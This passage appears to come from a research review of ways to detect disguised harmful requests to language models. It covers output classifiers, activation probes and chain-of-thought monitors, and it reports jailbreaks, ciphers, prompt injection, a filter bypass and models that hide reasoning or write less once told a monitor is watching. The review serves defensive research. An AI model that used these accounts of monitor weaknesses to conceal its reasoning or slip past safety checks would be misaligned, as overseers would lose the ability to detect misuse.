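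A more serious problem with the comparison is that the two systems used different models to classify the answers. The older system used a small model and the newer one used Haiku 3.5, which is also why the newer one cost about 50% more to run. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers are consistently more robust, so some or all of the improvement could come from using a larger model rather than from showing it the prompt. A fairer test would compare Haiku 3.5 reading only the answers with Haiku 3.5 reading the whole exchange, but Cunningham and colleagues do not report one.

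The argument for judging an answer together with its prompt still holds when the prompt contains the key to a disguised answer, as in the flavourings example. The red-teaming does not establish how much this matters across the attacks that people actually try.

### What the user has already seen

An exchange classifier that misses a harmful request at step 1 can act only after the model has started writing, and it cannot take back text that has reached the user. How much harmful text the user sees depends on how early in the answer the classifier can recognise harm. The guards that Mishra and colleagues trained on full answers achieved about 85% to 95% of their full-answer score when given only the first 30% of an answer. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, trained a monitor for partial answers, using examples with labels on individual tokens. After seeing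 18% of the tokens on average, it performed about as well as monitors that read the whole answer.

An early verdict can also be premature. For *NExT-Guard* (2026), human annotators marked the first harmful token in each of 300 answers. Li and colleagues' monitor and the streaming version of Qwen3Guard, an open guard model, both tended to intervene before that point, which the paper attributes to overreacting to keywords. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives a more favourable result. In its own test on answers without reasoning text, the first flag fell within the sentence that annotators had marked about 86% of the time. Stopping before any harm appears is useful if the answer was going to become harmful. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) describes a guard that tries to forecast this from likely continuations, but if it wrongly predicts harm, the user loses a harmless answer.

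Sharma and colleagues checked how often their 2025 system stopped too late. They took 10,000 of a model's answers to disguised requests about chemical weapons, of which the system blocked 96.7%. When the output filter blocked an answer, they cut it off at the token that triggered the filter and had a language model judge what remained. In 117 cases, or 1.17% of all attempts, the user would already have received harmful information. Scattered requests might leak less if the model begins by writing out the reassembled question, since the user would see only a question they already knew.

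The software around a classifier can add to the delay. In the 2025 bug bounty, one report seemed to show a method that worked on every question. The researchers traced the apparent success to an error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had flagged the answer.

Developers who use Claude through Anthropic's API have to plan for answers that stop partway. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, when a classifier intervenes, the answer ends with a code that marks it as a refusal, and any text already sent stays in the response. The developer's program must then remove or rewrite the turn that triggered the refusal, or clear the conversation, because otherwise the system will keep refusing.

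An operator can avoid some of this exposure by holding text back until a monitor has checked it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026) describes two modes available to customers of Amazon's cloud service. By default, the service checks each chunk of an answer before sending it, which delays the answer. In the other mode, it sends chunks immediately and checks them in the background, so a user may see inappropriate content before the check finishes. *SentGuard* (2026) releases only sentences that pass its check, and runs the check while the model writes the next ones. It argues that single tokens carry too little meaning for stable verdicts. But a monitor that holds text back still judges each passage without seeing the ones that follow, so it may release several passages that turn out to be harmful only once a later one completes them.

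## The view that the model's activations should be read

A model must work out what an encoded request means before it can give a useful answer. An activation probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input, can reuse that work, so it needs no list of decoders and does not have to decode Base64 or translate Zulu itself. It also takes very little extra compute, because the model computes the activations anyway. With the "apple" code, a probe could in principle detect a question about schools without being given the rule.

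If the model can't decode a request, a probe will find no harmful meaning in it, but the model can't give a useful answer either. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) tested probes on ciphers that a model could read only after fine-tuning, and found that the probes worked on those ciphers only once the model had learned them.

A probe can still miss a meaning that the model recovers. The model may recover it at a later layer or token than the one the probe reads, or the decoded meaning may produce different activations from the plain text used to train the probe. Frank's finding that a cipher weakens the signal that normally triggers refusal gives some reason to worry about both. Much of the research on probes is therefore about which layers and tokens to read and how to train the probes.

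### The formula for a linear probe

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. If ψ_t is the list of activations at token t, w is the list of weights and b is a constant, then:

z_t = w · ψ_t + b

p_t = 1 / (1 + e^(−z_t))

Suppose a probe reads only three activations, 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5, with weights 1.2, 0.4 and −0.6, and that b is −1. The raw score z is 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.3 − 1 = 0.7, which gives a probability of 0.67. A real probe does the same calculation with thousands of activations, and it can read several layers at once by joining their activations into one list.

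Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe of this kind on activations from all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4. They used whole conversations as training examples, and a text classifier gave each conversation a single label for how harmful it was. But in use, the probe has to give a verdict at every token, before it has seen the rest of the conversation. They changed the usual training method in two ways to deal with this mismatch.

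### Averaging over sixteen tokens

The first change was to average the raw scores of the latest 16 tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16

If one token scores 8 and the 15 before it each score −2, the average is −1.4, which gives a probability of 0.20. The single token's score alone would give a probability above 0.999. Averaging keeps one odd token from stopping an answer, but a harmful passage still can, because it should raise many scores in a row.

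In use, the probe replaces this average with a running one, which mixes each new score into the previous average. This requires storing only one number instead of the last 16 scores.

### Why a harmless opening should not count against the probe

The second change is to the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. The usual loss at a token is −ln(p) if the conversation is harmful and −ln(1 − p) if it is harmless.

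Two conversations might open with the same explanation of how a pin tumbler lock works, before the user plans a burglary in one and compares locks for a garden shed in the other. The opening is harmless in both, so the probe should give it a low probability of harm, such as 0.05. But the opening counts as harmful in the first conversation because the label covers the whole conversation. A probability of 0.05 gives a loss of 3.0 in the first conversation and 0.05 in the second, an average of about 1.5. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of only 0.69 in each. Ordinary training would therefore push the probe towards 0.5 on plainly harmless text, and at some thresholds the probe would then stop both conversations.

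Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving more weight to the tokens that the probe scores as most harmful:

loss = Σ w_t · loss_t, where w_t = e^(z̄_t / τ) / Σ_k e^(z̄_k / τ)

The sums run over all token positions, and w_t here is a weight on a token, not on an activation. The temperature τ controls how unequal the weights are, and the researchers set it to 1. The table shows the burglary conversation at three positions.

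| Position | Averaged score | Probability | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | −3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.0025 |
| Opening, later | −3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.0025 |
| Burglary plan | 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.995 |

With equal weights, the average loss would be 2.05, nearly all of it from the opening. The weighted loss is 0.06, so scoring the opening as harmless adds very little to the probe's loss.

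The same weights penalize false alarms heavily. If the shed conversation had scores of −3, −3 and 3, its weighted loss would be 3.03, compared with 1.05 under equal weights. This suits a monitor that runs during the answer, since a single flag is enough to cut off a harmless reply.

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, address the cause of the problem by labelling smaller pieces of each conversation. A language model divides the conversation into chunks, such as one request or one action, and judges each chunk using only the conversation up to that point. The lock explanation would then have its own harmless label. They still use this kind of weighting, called a softmax-weighted loss, within each chunk, because a chunk can also begin harmlessly. Chunk labels also let a probe learn to lower its score when the model refuses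 a harmful request, so the refusal reaches the user.

### What each change contributed

Cunningham and colleagues tested their probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teaming, with the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. They measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful answers that the probe never flagged. Either change alone lowered this rate, and using both lowered it most. The combination also did better than the loss that blends current and maximum scores, which Sharma and colleagues had used for their 2025 output filter. A window of about 16 tokens worked best, and much shorter or longer ones did worse.

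Attacks succeeded about 1.4% of the time when the probe used all layers, and more often whenever it used fewer. The full probe did better than the smaller of two text classifiers and almost as well as the larger one, which the team had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. But it flagged more harmless science requests than the text classifiers did.

These results probably make the probe look somewhat better than it is. A flag at any point counted as a successful defence, even if the user might already have received harmful text, which the researchers acknowledge may understate the attack success rate. The attacks were also recorded beforehand, so nobody could adjust them in response to the probe.

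He et al., who include two of the researchers behind the original probe, argue that the softmax-weighted loss lets a few alarming words dominate the verdict. Their alternative averages the eight highest-scoring windows in a conversation, so a high score requires several passages to look harmful. For harmless conversations, they add a penalty when the suspicious windows have very uneven scores. On chemical weapons data, their method raised log-space AUROC, which emphasises low false positive rates, from 78.9 to 81.7 for a probe on Llama 3.1 8B, from 73.5 to 76.2 on Qwen3 8B and from 76.4 to 78.1 on Gemma 2 9B. The improvement is consistent but modest, and for Llama it is about as large as the variation between training runs.

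In the same study, the choice of activations made a larger difference. Most probes read the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its results. He et al. also tried the separate outputs of each layer's attention, which moves information between tokens, and its MLP, which processes each token by itself. On the chemical data, MLP outputs beat the residual stream by 12.0, 6.6 and 10.9 points on the three models. On the biological data, the best choice varied by model, and the gains were only about 1.5 to 3.6 points.

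### How deep in the model the meaning appears

Several studies find that harmfulness is easier to detect in later layers. In *NeuroBreak* (2025), the accuracy of linear probes trained on 3,600 prompts and evaluated on 400 ranged from 76% in the shallow layers to 93% in later ones.

Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, measured how signs of harmfulness develop across the layers of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. At each layer, they found the direction in activation space that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, then measured how closely the activation at a prompt's last token aligned with it. They averaged the results over 500 sampled prompts per model. For harmful prompts, the alignment was near zero until about layer 8, then rose steadily through layer 32, the last. For harmless prompts, it stayed close to zero.

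They also built a classifier from the shape of this rise and tested it with different sets of layers. The table gives its F1 scores out of 100, which penalize both missed harm and false alarms.

| Layers used | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 80.4 | 79.9 | 83.2 |
| Middle third | 84.2 | 84.7 | 87.1 |
| Last third | 84.9 | 83.8 | 88.0 |
| Best single layer | 85.5 | 85.0 | 88.5 |
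| All | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 |
| All, with random directions | 77.2 | 76.9 | 79.9 |

Using every layer again worked best, although a single well-chosen layer came within about a point. Randomly chosen directions, the baseline in the last row, scored about 77 to 80, so the first third of the layers added only about three points to what almost any measurement of the activations would give.

Mohammad and Bayazıt also recorded the layer at which the harm signal first passed a threshold. In Llama this was around layer 7 for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) and layer 14 for direct harmful requests. They attribute the steady rise for jailbreaks to harmful intent gradually becoming clear, but that doesn't explain why the signal starts earlier for a disguised request than for an open one. The early layers may be responding to the distinctive style of jailbreak prompts,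 in which case part of the rise doesn't reflect meaning.

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, separates wording from meaning more carefully, using 120 harmless messages. In each, someone shares something they made, such as a birdhouse, and wants either praise or criticism. The messages come in pairs with identical endings, and only an earlier clause shows what the person wants. Kwon trained probes on the activations just before the reply and tested them on phrasings not in the training set. A classifier that used only word counts scored 48%, no better than guessing.

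In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe was 74% accurate at layer 6, 94% at layer 18 and 100% at layer 24 of 36. When Kwon deliberately let the wording reveal the answer, accuracy was 100% even at layer 6. Vocabulary alone can therefore produce a strong signal in early layers, so a signal that builds with depth is better evidence that the model has inferred something. The depth varies between models. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the probe reached 99% by layer 10. At their best layers, probes reached 100% in all six models Kwon tested, which had about 3 to 14 billion parameters, and 99% in a further check on a 32-billion-parameter model.

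Kwon then tested when the models use this information, by adding the "wants praise" direction to the activations at one layer and checking whether the reply changed. By default, Qwen2.5-3B avoided unwanted criticism in 65% of replies to people who wanted praise. Adding the direction at layer 24 barely changed this rate, but adding it at layer 28 raised the rate to 100%. The model therefore represented the person's intent several layers before that intent could easily affect its reply, and its replies often did not reflect that intent. A probe could use such information even when safety training has not taught the model to act on it.

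Neither study used encoded prompts. A cipher adds a step before the model can work out intent, so the meaning might appear in later layers than it does for plain text. Fang and Marks's ROT13 experiment, where decoded words showed up best in fairly late layers, is consistent with this. Until someone measures this for encoded requests, reading all the layers is safer than choosing one that works well on plain text.

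### Reading the last token of the prompt

In the models these studies use, each token's activations can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. Only the last token's activations can reflect the whole prompt, so many probes read just those. Mohammad and Bayazıt's classifier scored 86.3 on Llama with the last token, 84.1 with an average over all tokens and 80.6 with the first.

*Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) shows how this can fail. Doda tested probes trained only on plain prompts, in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, on harmful requests both alone and inside longer jailbreak prompts. The probes caught about 95% of the plain requests in every model. When the same requests were inside jailbreaks, the probes caught 87% in Mistral 7B, 72% in Llama 3.1 8B and 64% in OLMo 3 7B. Probes with more capacity did little better in two models and did worse in the third.

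Doda could locate the original request inside 279 of the 696 missed prompts. In all 279, the same probe gave a high score at the request's own tokens, but the score had dropped by the last token. The surrounding text had apparently changed what the final activations represented.

Taking the highest score from anywhere in the prompt flagged every jailbreak, but also every prompt in XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous (such as how to kill a computer process). The probes had been trained only on last tokens, so they had not learned to give low scores elsewhere. The softmax-weighted loss trains them to do this because it penalises the highest score in a harmless conversation, whatever its position.

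Doda had more success with the sequence of activations as a whole. This method fits one statistical model to the way activations change across harmful prompts and another to the way they change across harmless ones. It then compares how well each explains a new prompt of T tokens:

score = (1/T) · [ln P(sequence | harmful) − ln P(sequence | harmless)]

This method caught 652 of the 696 jailbreaks that the last-token probes had missed. It also flagged only 6% to 15% of the XSTest prompts, while the last-token probes flagged 23% to 36%. Doda presents it as a diagnostic tool, not a finished monitor. The results show that the useful information can be spread along the prompt, at least when the harmful request is still in readable language.

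### Asking the model to classify the prompt

An operator can also change what the model is doing when the probe reads it. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, add a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to begin its response by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The model never writes that response. The system works like this:

1. The model processes the user's prompt and stores its intermediate results.
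2. The system adds the instruction, which is 29 tokens long, and the model processes those tokens too.
3. The probe reads the activations at the instruction's last token.
4. The system discards the instruction and its results, and the model answers the original prompt as if nothing had happened.

David and Fomin tried this on three open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, using 13 public collections of prompts, nine of which contained malicious ones. They always tested a probe on a collection left out of its training. Asking for a malicious-or-benign verdict improved AUROC in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and malicious collection. To find out why, they also tried instructions that left out parts of this request. The table shows the average change in AUROC, in percentage points, compared with adding no instruction.

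| Measure | Added instruction | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | Read the message carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| AUROC | Classify as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| AUROC | Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |
| True positive rate* | Read the message carefully | −9.1 | +4.7 | +17.3 |
| True positive rate* | Classify as A or B | −8.4 | +4.2 | +17.6 |
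| True positive rate* | Classify as malicious or benign | +19.6 | +4.5 | +24.2 |

*At a false positive rate of 1%.

Asking the model to sort prompts into "A" and "B", without explaining the letters, improved the overall ranking (AUROC) about as much as naming the real categories. Preparing to classify seems to make malicious and harmless prompts easier to tell apart, whatever the categories are, though David and Fomin don't know why. At a strict threshold, the kind an operator would use, naming the real categories was clearly better in Llama and somewhat better in Gemma. But Llama's average true positive rate rose only from 31% to 51%, so the probe still missed about half of the malicious prompts. Qwen gained little on either measure, perhaps because its AUROC was already high.

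The instruction gives the model a little more processing before the probe reads its activations, which might help with an encoding that the model can almost decode. But the test prompts used ordinary chat formats, and David and Fomin call any extension to other formats, such as code or tables, a conjecture.

### Reading while the model answers

A probe at the end of the prompt cannot detect a meaning that the model has not yet recovered. By that point the model has passed the prompt through its layers once, and some codes take more steps to decode than one pass allows. GPT-4, for example, could rarely decode shifted words without writing out each letter. At the end of such a prompt, the activations might show that the text is in code and that decoding comes next. They would not contain "What is the capital of Hawaii?" if the model recovers that question only by writing it out. The appended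 classification question doesn't solve this, because the model has no chance to write anything before the probe reads its activations.

A probe that keeps reading activations while the model responds can detect the question as the model decodes it, in either the reasoning trace or the answer. It can also catch a request whose scattered parts the model first joins in its reply. Cunningham and colleagues' probe works this way, scoring every token of the exchange.

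*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) proposes a more limited version that reads only the first few tokens of the answer. It is meant for attacks in which the attacker supplies the start of the model's reply. In November 2026, Mitra added a note saying that errors in the evaluation code had left the paper's experimental results, including those for this probe, unsupported. It is therefore unknown how much the method helps.

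Mitra's theoretical argument does not depend on the experiments. It concerns defences that act only when the activations at one layer look unlike those of harmless text. These defences will miss any attack whose activations look harmless at that layer, and checking again at each new token doesn't help while they still do. This is nearly true by definition, and it gives only limited support for reading the answer. A later reading helps if the activations have changed by then in a way the probe can detect, and only an experiment can show whether they have.

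The best recent evidence for continuous reading comes from Alfano and colleagues' Iris Cyber Probe, which monitors Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters, for help with cyberattacks. The probe is a small recurrent network that keeps a summary of earlier tokens and updates it with each new one. It reads the user's requests and the model's reasoning and actions. A harmful chunk can include both an action and the reasoning that led to it, so training rewards the probe for raising the alarm before the model acts.

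The probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks with a threshold set to flag at most 5% of a set of difficult harmless conversations. A text monitor using the language model Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. This result is unusual, since Alfano and colleagues note that probes alone tend to be less accurate than monitors based on language models. They trained their probe on over a million chunks labelled under the same policy as the test, which may explain part of its lead.

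They also replayed attacks that an outside company, Gray Swan, had developed against Beam. The probe reduced the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. The lower figure counts an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it at any point before the response ended, so some harmful text could already have reached the user. The study did not compare the same probe with and without access to the answer, or report results for encoded requests separately. The main argument for reading past the end of an encoded prompt is still based on how models decode.

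### Adaptation and other limits

The main objection to probes is that attackers, or models whose training rewards avoiding detection, may learn to produce activations that a probe scores as harmless. He and colleagues concede that they did not test their probe against attackers who knew about it and were trying to defeat it. Mohammad and Bayazıt expect their method to be harder to evade than a single score, because it measures several features of the rise across layers, but accept that someone who knew the directions it uses might still evade it. The Gray Swan attacks don't resolve this question either, because they were replayed and the attackers could not respond to the probe.

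It is also uncertain what a probe has learned to detect. David and Fomin explicitly do not claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself, and He and colleagues report that long expert conversations full of technical terms still cause errors.

Unlike an input filter, a probe needs access to the model's activations. Operators also generally have to train a new probe for each model, because different models represent the same meaning with different activations.

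## The view that the model's written reasoning should be read

If a model decodes a request in its reasoning trace, as o1 did with the ROT13 request, a monitor can read the result in plain language. The monitor doesn't need a list of decoders. Unlike an activation probe, it also generally doesn't need retraining for each new model, because any competent language model can read English. Since the trace comes before the answer, the monitor can stop a response before any harmful text reaches users, provided the operator hides the trace from them.

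All of this depends on the model writing down the decoded request. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) say a model might reason in writing because it can't complete the task otherwise (necessity) or because it tends to (propensity). They consider monitoring that relies on propensity less robust, because the tendency can change if training gives the model an incentive to hide its reasoning.

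### The argument from necessity

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which process each token through a fixed stack of layers. A layer can use results from lower layers, at the same token or earlier ones, but not from higher layers. To get a high layer's result back to a low layer, the model has to write a token and read it as new input. Korbak and colleagues conclude that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps must pass through the written text, which works as a kind of memory.

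For a model with L layers that has already written n tokens, the longest possible series of steps behind the next token is:

steps = (n + 1) × L

A model with 80 layers can therefore take at most 80 steps in a row before it writes its first token, but 8,080 before it writes its 101st. A longer prompt doesn't raise the limit, because the model processes the extra tokens in parallel.

If decoding a request takes more steps than the model's layers can perform in one pass, the model has to write down intermediate results. Korbak and colleagues add that people can usually read these results, because models learn from human text and carry its patterns into their reasoning. The decoded request should then appear in the written reasoning in plain words, or at least in readable pieces.

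This argument applies less well to common ciphers than it seems to. Each letter in a ROT13 message can be decoded independently, so a model could in principle decode them all at once, however few layers it has. GPT-4 usually had to write out each letter of a shifted word, but probably because it had not learned to decode the word internally. The argument applies better to text encoded several times, since a reader generally has to undo one encoding before starting on the next. For most codes in ordinary use, whether a model needs to write out the decoding depends on what it has learned, so the next version may not need to.

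### Encodings that a model reads fluently

A capable model may start planning its answer to a request in Base64 or a rare language without decoding it in writing, much as someone fluent in Spanish can answer a Spanish question without translating it first. If the prompt sets up a private vocabulary, the trace could even keep to the user's terms and discuss how to choose a good "apple" for a six-year-old. A monitor would then need the prompt to interpret the trace, as it would to interpret the answer.

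A model can also write its steps down in a form that is hard to read. Fang and Marks could not get any of the open models they tried to reason coherently in ROT13 by prompting alone, which supports the idea that plain language is the default, but they succeeded by fine-tuning. One test question asked for the capital of the birth state of America's first woman in space, so the model had to work out "Sally Ride" and then "California". On questions like this, the fine-tuned model's coded reasoning identified the person correctly 73.5% of the time and the state 83.7% of the time. A monitor could easily decode ROT13, but a less familiar code would be harder.

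There appears to be no published count of how often reasoning models write out a request they have decoded. The closest evidence comes from METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave three models maths problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, along with a clue to each answer. A model that then answered correctly had almost certainly used the clue, so the researchers could check whether its written reasoning showed that it had.

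Some of the 131 clues stated the answer. Others had to be worked out, such as one that gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. Solving such a clue resembles decoding, because the model has the text from the start but not its meaning. METR also measured whether each model could solve each clue without writing out its reasoning. It classed a clue as requiring written reasoning if, without it, the model gave the right solution a probability of 1% or less.

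In 21,272 runs with clues of that kind, METR found only three in which the trace plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue. METR also built a detector from OpenAI's o3 model, which was given the problem, the trace and the answer but not the clue. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue, with a false positive rate of 3.8%. It did about as well on clues that the models could read without a trace, even though the models often failed to mention those. A trace that reaches the answer to a very hard problem without solving it may itself suggest that the model used a clue. Similarly, a trace that discusses how to open a lock reveals the subject of a coded request without quoting it.

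These results are encouraging for trace monitoring, but the conditions were favourable. METR used an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and kept only clues that a model could solve at least 95% of the time. The 3.8% false positive rate is also far above the 0.1% that Anthropic allowed for its classifiers, although the two rates come from very different kinds of text.

Dhoot (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, found a similar pattern in 11 models from six families. Each question came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. Models often followed the hint without saying so when it stated the answer outright. When they had to compute the answer from a rule, the rate at which they silently followed the hint fell nearly to the baseline, which is how often they chose the same wrong answer without a hint. By analogy, a trace is most likely to omit a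 decoded request when the model can decode it easily.

### What traces leave out

Several studies have measured how complete traces are when the model can do the task without writing one. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic added hints to questions and checked whether models that used the hints mentioned them in their traces. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Anthropic noted that the models did not need a trace for these tasks.

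*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared the reasoning traces of 12 open models with their answers. The models received 498 multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key, and in 10,506 cases they gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Young searched the trace and the answer separately for words related to the hint.

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits the hint |
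|---|---|---|
| Trace mentions the hint | 3,402 (32.4%) | 5,820 (55.4%) |
| Trace omits the hint | 48 (0.5%) | 1,236 (11.8%) |

The percentages are shares of all 10,506 cases. In 63% of the 9,222 cases where the trace mentioned the hint, the answer did not. A monitor reading only answers would therefore miss most of what the traces disclosed, while one reading only traces would miss very little of what the answers disclosed. The share of cases in which only the trace acknowledged the hint varied widely by model, from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers mentioned the hint.

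Young's method has two weaknesses with opposite effects. The search terms included common words such as "pattern", "source" and "evaluation", which a long trace might contain by chance, so the traces may look more complete than they are. But Young also counted every wrong answer that matched the hint as influenced by it, even if the model would have given that answer anyway, so some of the 11.8% may be cases with no influence to report.

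Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to calling a trace unfaithful merely because it omits a hint. A trace compresses a lot of computation into a short narrative, so it can be accurate but incomplete. In some models, more than half of the traces labelled unfaithful for omitting a hint counted as faithful under other tests. This distinction matters for deciding whether a model is deceptive, but it matters less for a monitor looking for a decoded request, because the monitor cannot read what the trace omits, whatever the reason.

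### Monitors with and without the trace

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, compared how the same monitors performed with and without seeing an agent's reasoning. They gave nine language models control of a computer in a sealed test environment and asked them to carry out 52 harmful tasks, such as disabling a firewall. Four language models then served as monitors. The table shows the share of harmful tasks each monitor flagged, averaged over the nine agents.

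| Monitor | Actions only | Actions, reasoning and the user's instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.3% | 78.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.2% | 71.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| GPT-4o | 69.4% | 81.4% |

The overall average rose from 65% to 77%. In one case, an agent copied image files into another folder, which looks like an ordinary backup. The monitor passed the commands when it could read only those, but flagged them when it could also read the agent's reasoning, where the agent described the transfer as stealthy.

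The reasoning may not explain the whole difference, because the monitors that received it also received the user's instruction, which in the image example described the requested transfer as stealthy and unauthorised. Tian and colleagues also excluded from the actions-only condition any task that an agent refused immediately, so the two columns cover slightly different tasks. Every task was harmful, so a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

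In five of the 36 combinations of agent and monitor, the monitor caught less with the reasoning than without it. In one example, an agent overloaded a computer's processor and shut the machine down. The monitor flagged this as harmful when given only the commands, but classified it as a legitimate stress test when the reasoning was included.

*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2025) introduces Meta's system of the same name, which includes an input classifier and a monitor that audits reasoning. According to The Hacker News' *Meta launches LlamaFirewall framework* (2025), the classifier, PromptGuard 2, screens incoming text for jailbreaks and injected instructions. The auditor, Agent Alignment Checks, inspects an agent's reasoning for signs that such instructions have hijacked its goal. Meta tested the two on the same agent tasks. Korbak and colleagues cite this work as part of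 their evidence that a monitor with access to the model's reasoning could catch misbehaviour more effectively than one that sees only actions.

Both projects concern agents' actions, and LlamaFirewall's auditor also addresses prompt injection rather than coded requests. In a typical injection, an innocent user asks for a summary of a web page, and the page contains hidden instructions to do something else. If the agent follows them, an auditor can detect that it has drifted from the user's goal. But if the user encodes a harmful request, an agent that carries it out hasn't drifted from the user's goal, so the auditor would need to judge the goal itself.

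The experiment by Tian and colleagues is closer to this case because the user had the harmful aim, but the instructions were in plain language. If the instructions were encoded, a reasoning trace that restated them in English would probably add more, because the monitor couldn't get the same information from the prompt.

### Finding the harmful steps in a trace

A trace can contain a harmful request in plain words and still end in a refusal, as o1's did. A trace monitor therefore has to judge what the model is doing with the request, and ordinary guard models seem to do this poorly. *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which two widely used text classifiers scored up to 20 F1 points lower on reasoning traces, which mix safe and unsafe passages, than on ordinary text.

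Kakkar and colleagues collected 1,018 traces in which four open models at least partly complied with harmful requests. After people labelled a small sample to set the standard, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave each of the 56,931 sentences one of 16 labels. Some labels describe harmful steps, such as breaking a task into parts or explaining away a reason to refuse, while others describe caution or neutral text. The right label can depend on what follows. For example, "This activity is illegal" is a genuine warning if the model then refuses, but not if it goes on to give harmful instructions.

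Linear probes had an average F1 score above 0.85 when they only had to separate harmful sentences from safe ones, but scored between 0.46 and 0.50 when they had to use all 16 labels. The best ready-made language model scored 0.56, and a model with only 3 billion parameters reached 0.64 after fine-tuning on the labelled sentences. These detectors judged each sentence separately, so a monitor that read the surrounding trace might do better.

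An operator who only wants to block harmful responses could rely on the simpler distinction. But the collection contains no traces from ordinary harmless requests, so the scores don't measure how often such a monitor would interrupt legitimate users. The traces also gave little warning of harmful content. In 70% of those that reached it, none of the five sentences before it expressed caution or argued for compliance.

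A monitor can also read the model's activations while the model writes the trace. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) compared this with having language models judge the text. Both methods had to predict whether the final answer would be harmful, for seven reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The best judge averaged an AUROC of 0.82. Activation probes that kept the strongest signals from the whole prompt and trace averaged 0.96 when trained on each model's own responses.

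The comparison favours the probes, which were trained for the task and could use the prompt as well as the trace. They were also less dependable on new material. Probes trained on one set of prompts and tested on another had AUROCs ranging from 0.88 down to 0.31, which is worse than guessing. Adding a classifier that tracked changes in the probe's score over time helped most where the probe was weak.

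Chrabąszcz and colleagues also found that the trace and the answer did not match in 3% to 12% of cases, for instance when a harmful answer followed a safe-looking trace. The probes, which read the model's activations, caught only about 40% of those harmful answers at a false positive rate of 5%.

### GPT-6 Astra's shorter traces

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the evaluation, in which a monitor answered questions about what the model had done, such as whether a planted hint had influenced it. The monitor always saw the inputs, along with the trace, the actions and outputs, or all of these.

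Monitors with access to the trace still did substantially better than monitors limited to actions. But trace-only and full-access monitoring both worked less well on Astra than on Sol at most trace lengths, while monitoring from actions alone improved. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to Astra's shorter traces, which often left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needed and were more often empty or nearly empty. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote longer traces, but it persisted in two of the test environments, where Astra's trace gave a seemingly independent reason for an answer that the planted information had influenced.

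Astra can also do much more without written reasoning. When the UK AI Security Institute measured this, Astra could solve maths problems that would take a person 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute did not test decoding, but Astra can probably do more of that internally too, which weakens the argument from necessity. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) also mentions media reports that Astra has a "looped" design, which would let it reason more without writing. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. If the reports are right, the fixed number of layers in the formula above would no longer limit how much Astra can reason without writing.

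Astra also has more control over its traces. OpenAI told models how to reason, for example by avoiding certain words or alternating capital and small letters. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. When told to think about anything except a trivia question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk in its trace and then answered the question correctly. This control matters for misuse as well as misbehaviour, because the person who writes an encoded request can also include instructions about the trace.

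OpenAI then told Astra to attack a decoy system. When the prompt did not mention monitoring, a trace-only monitor caught every successful attack. When OpenAI told Astra that such a monitor was present, without asking it to evade the monitor, Astra wrote less and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. Some successful attacks had no trace. A monitor that also had access to the actions caught all of them.

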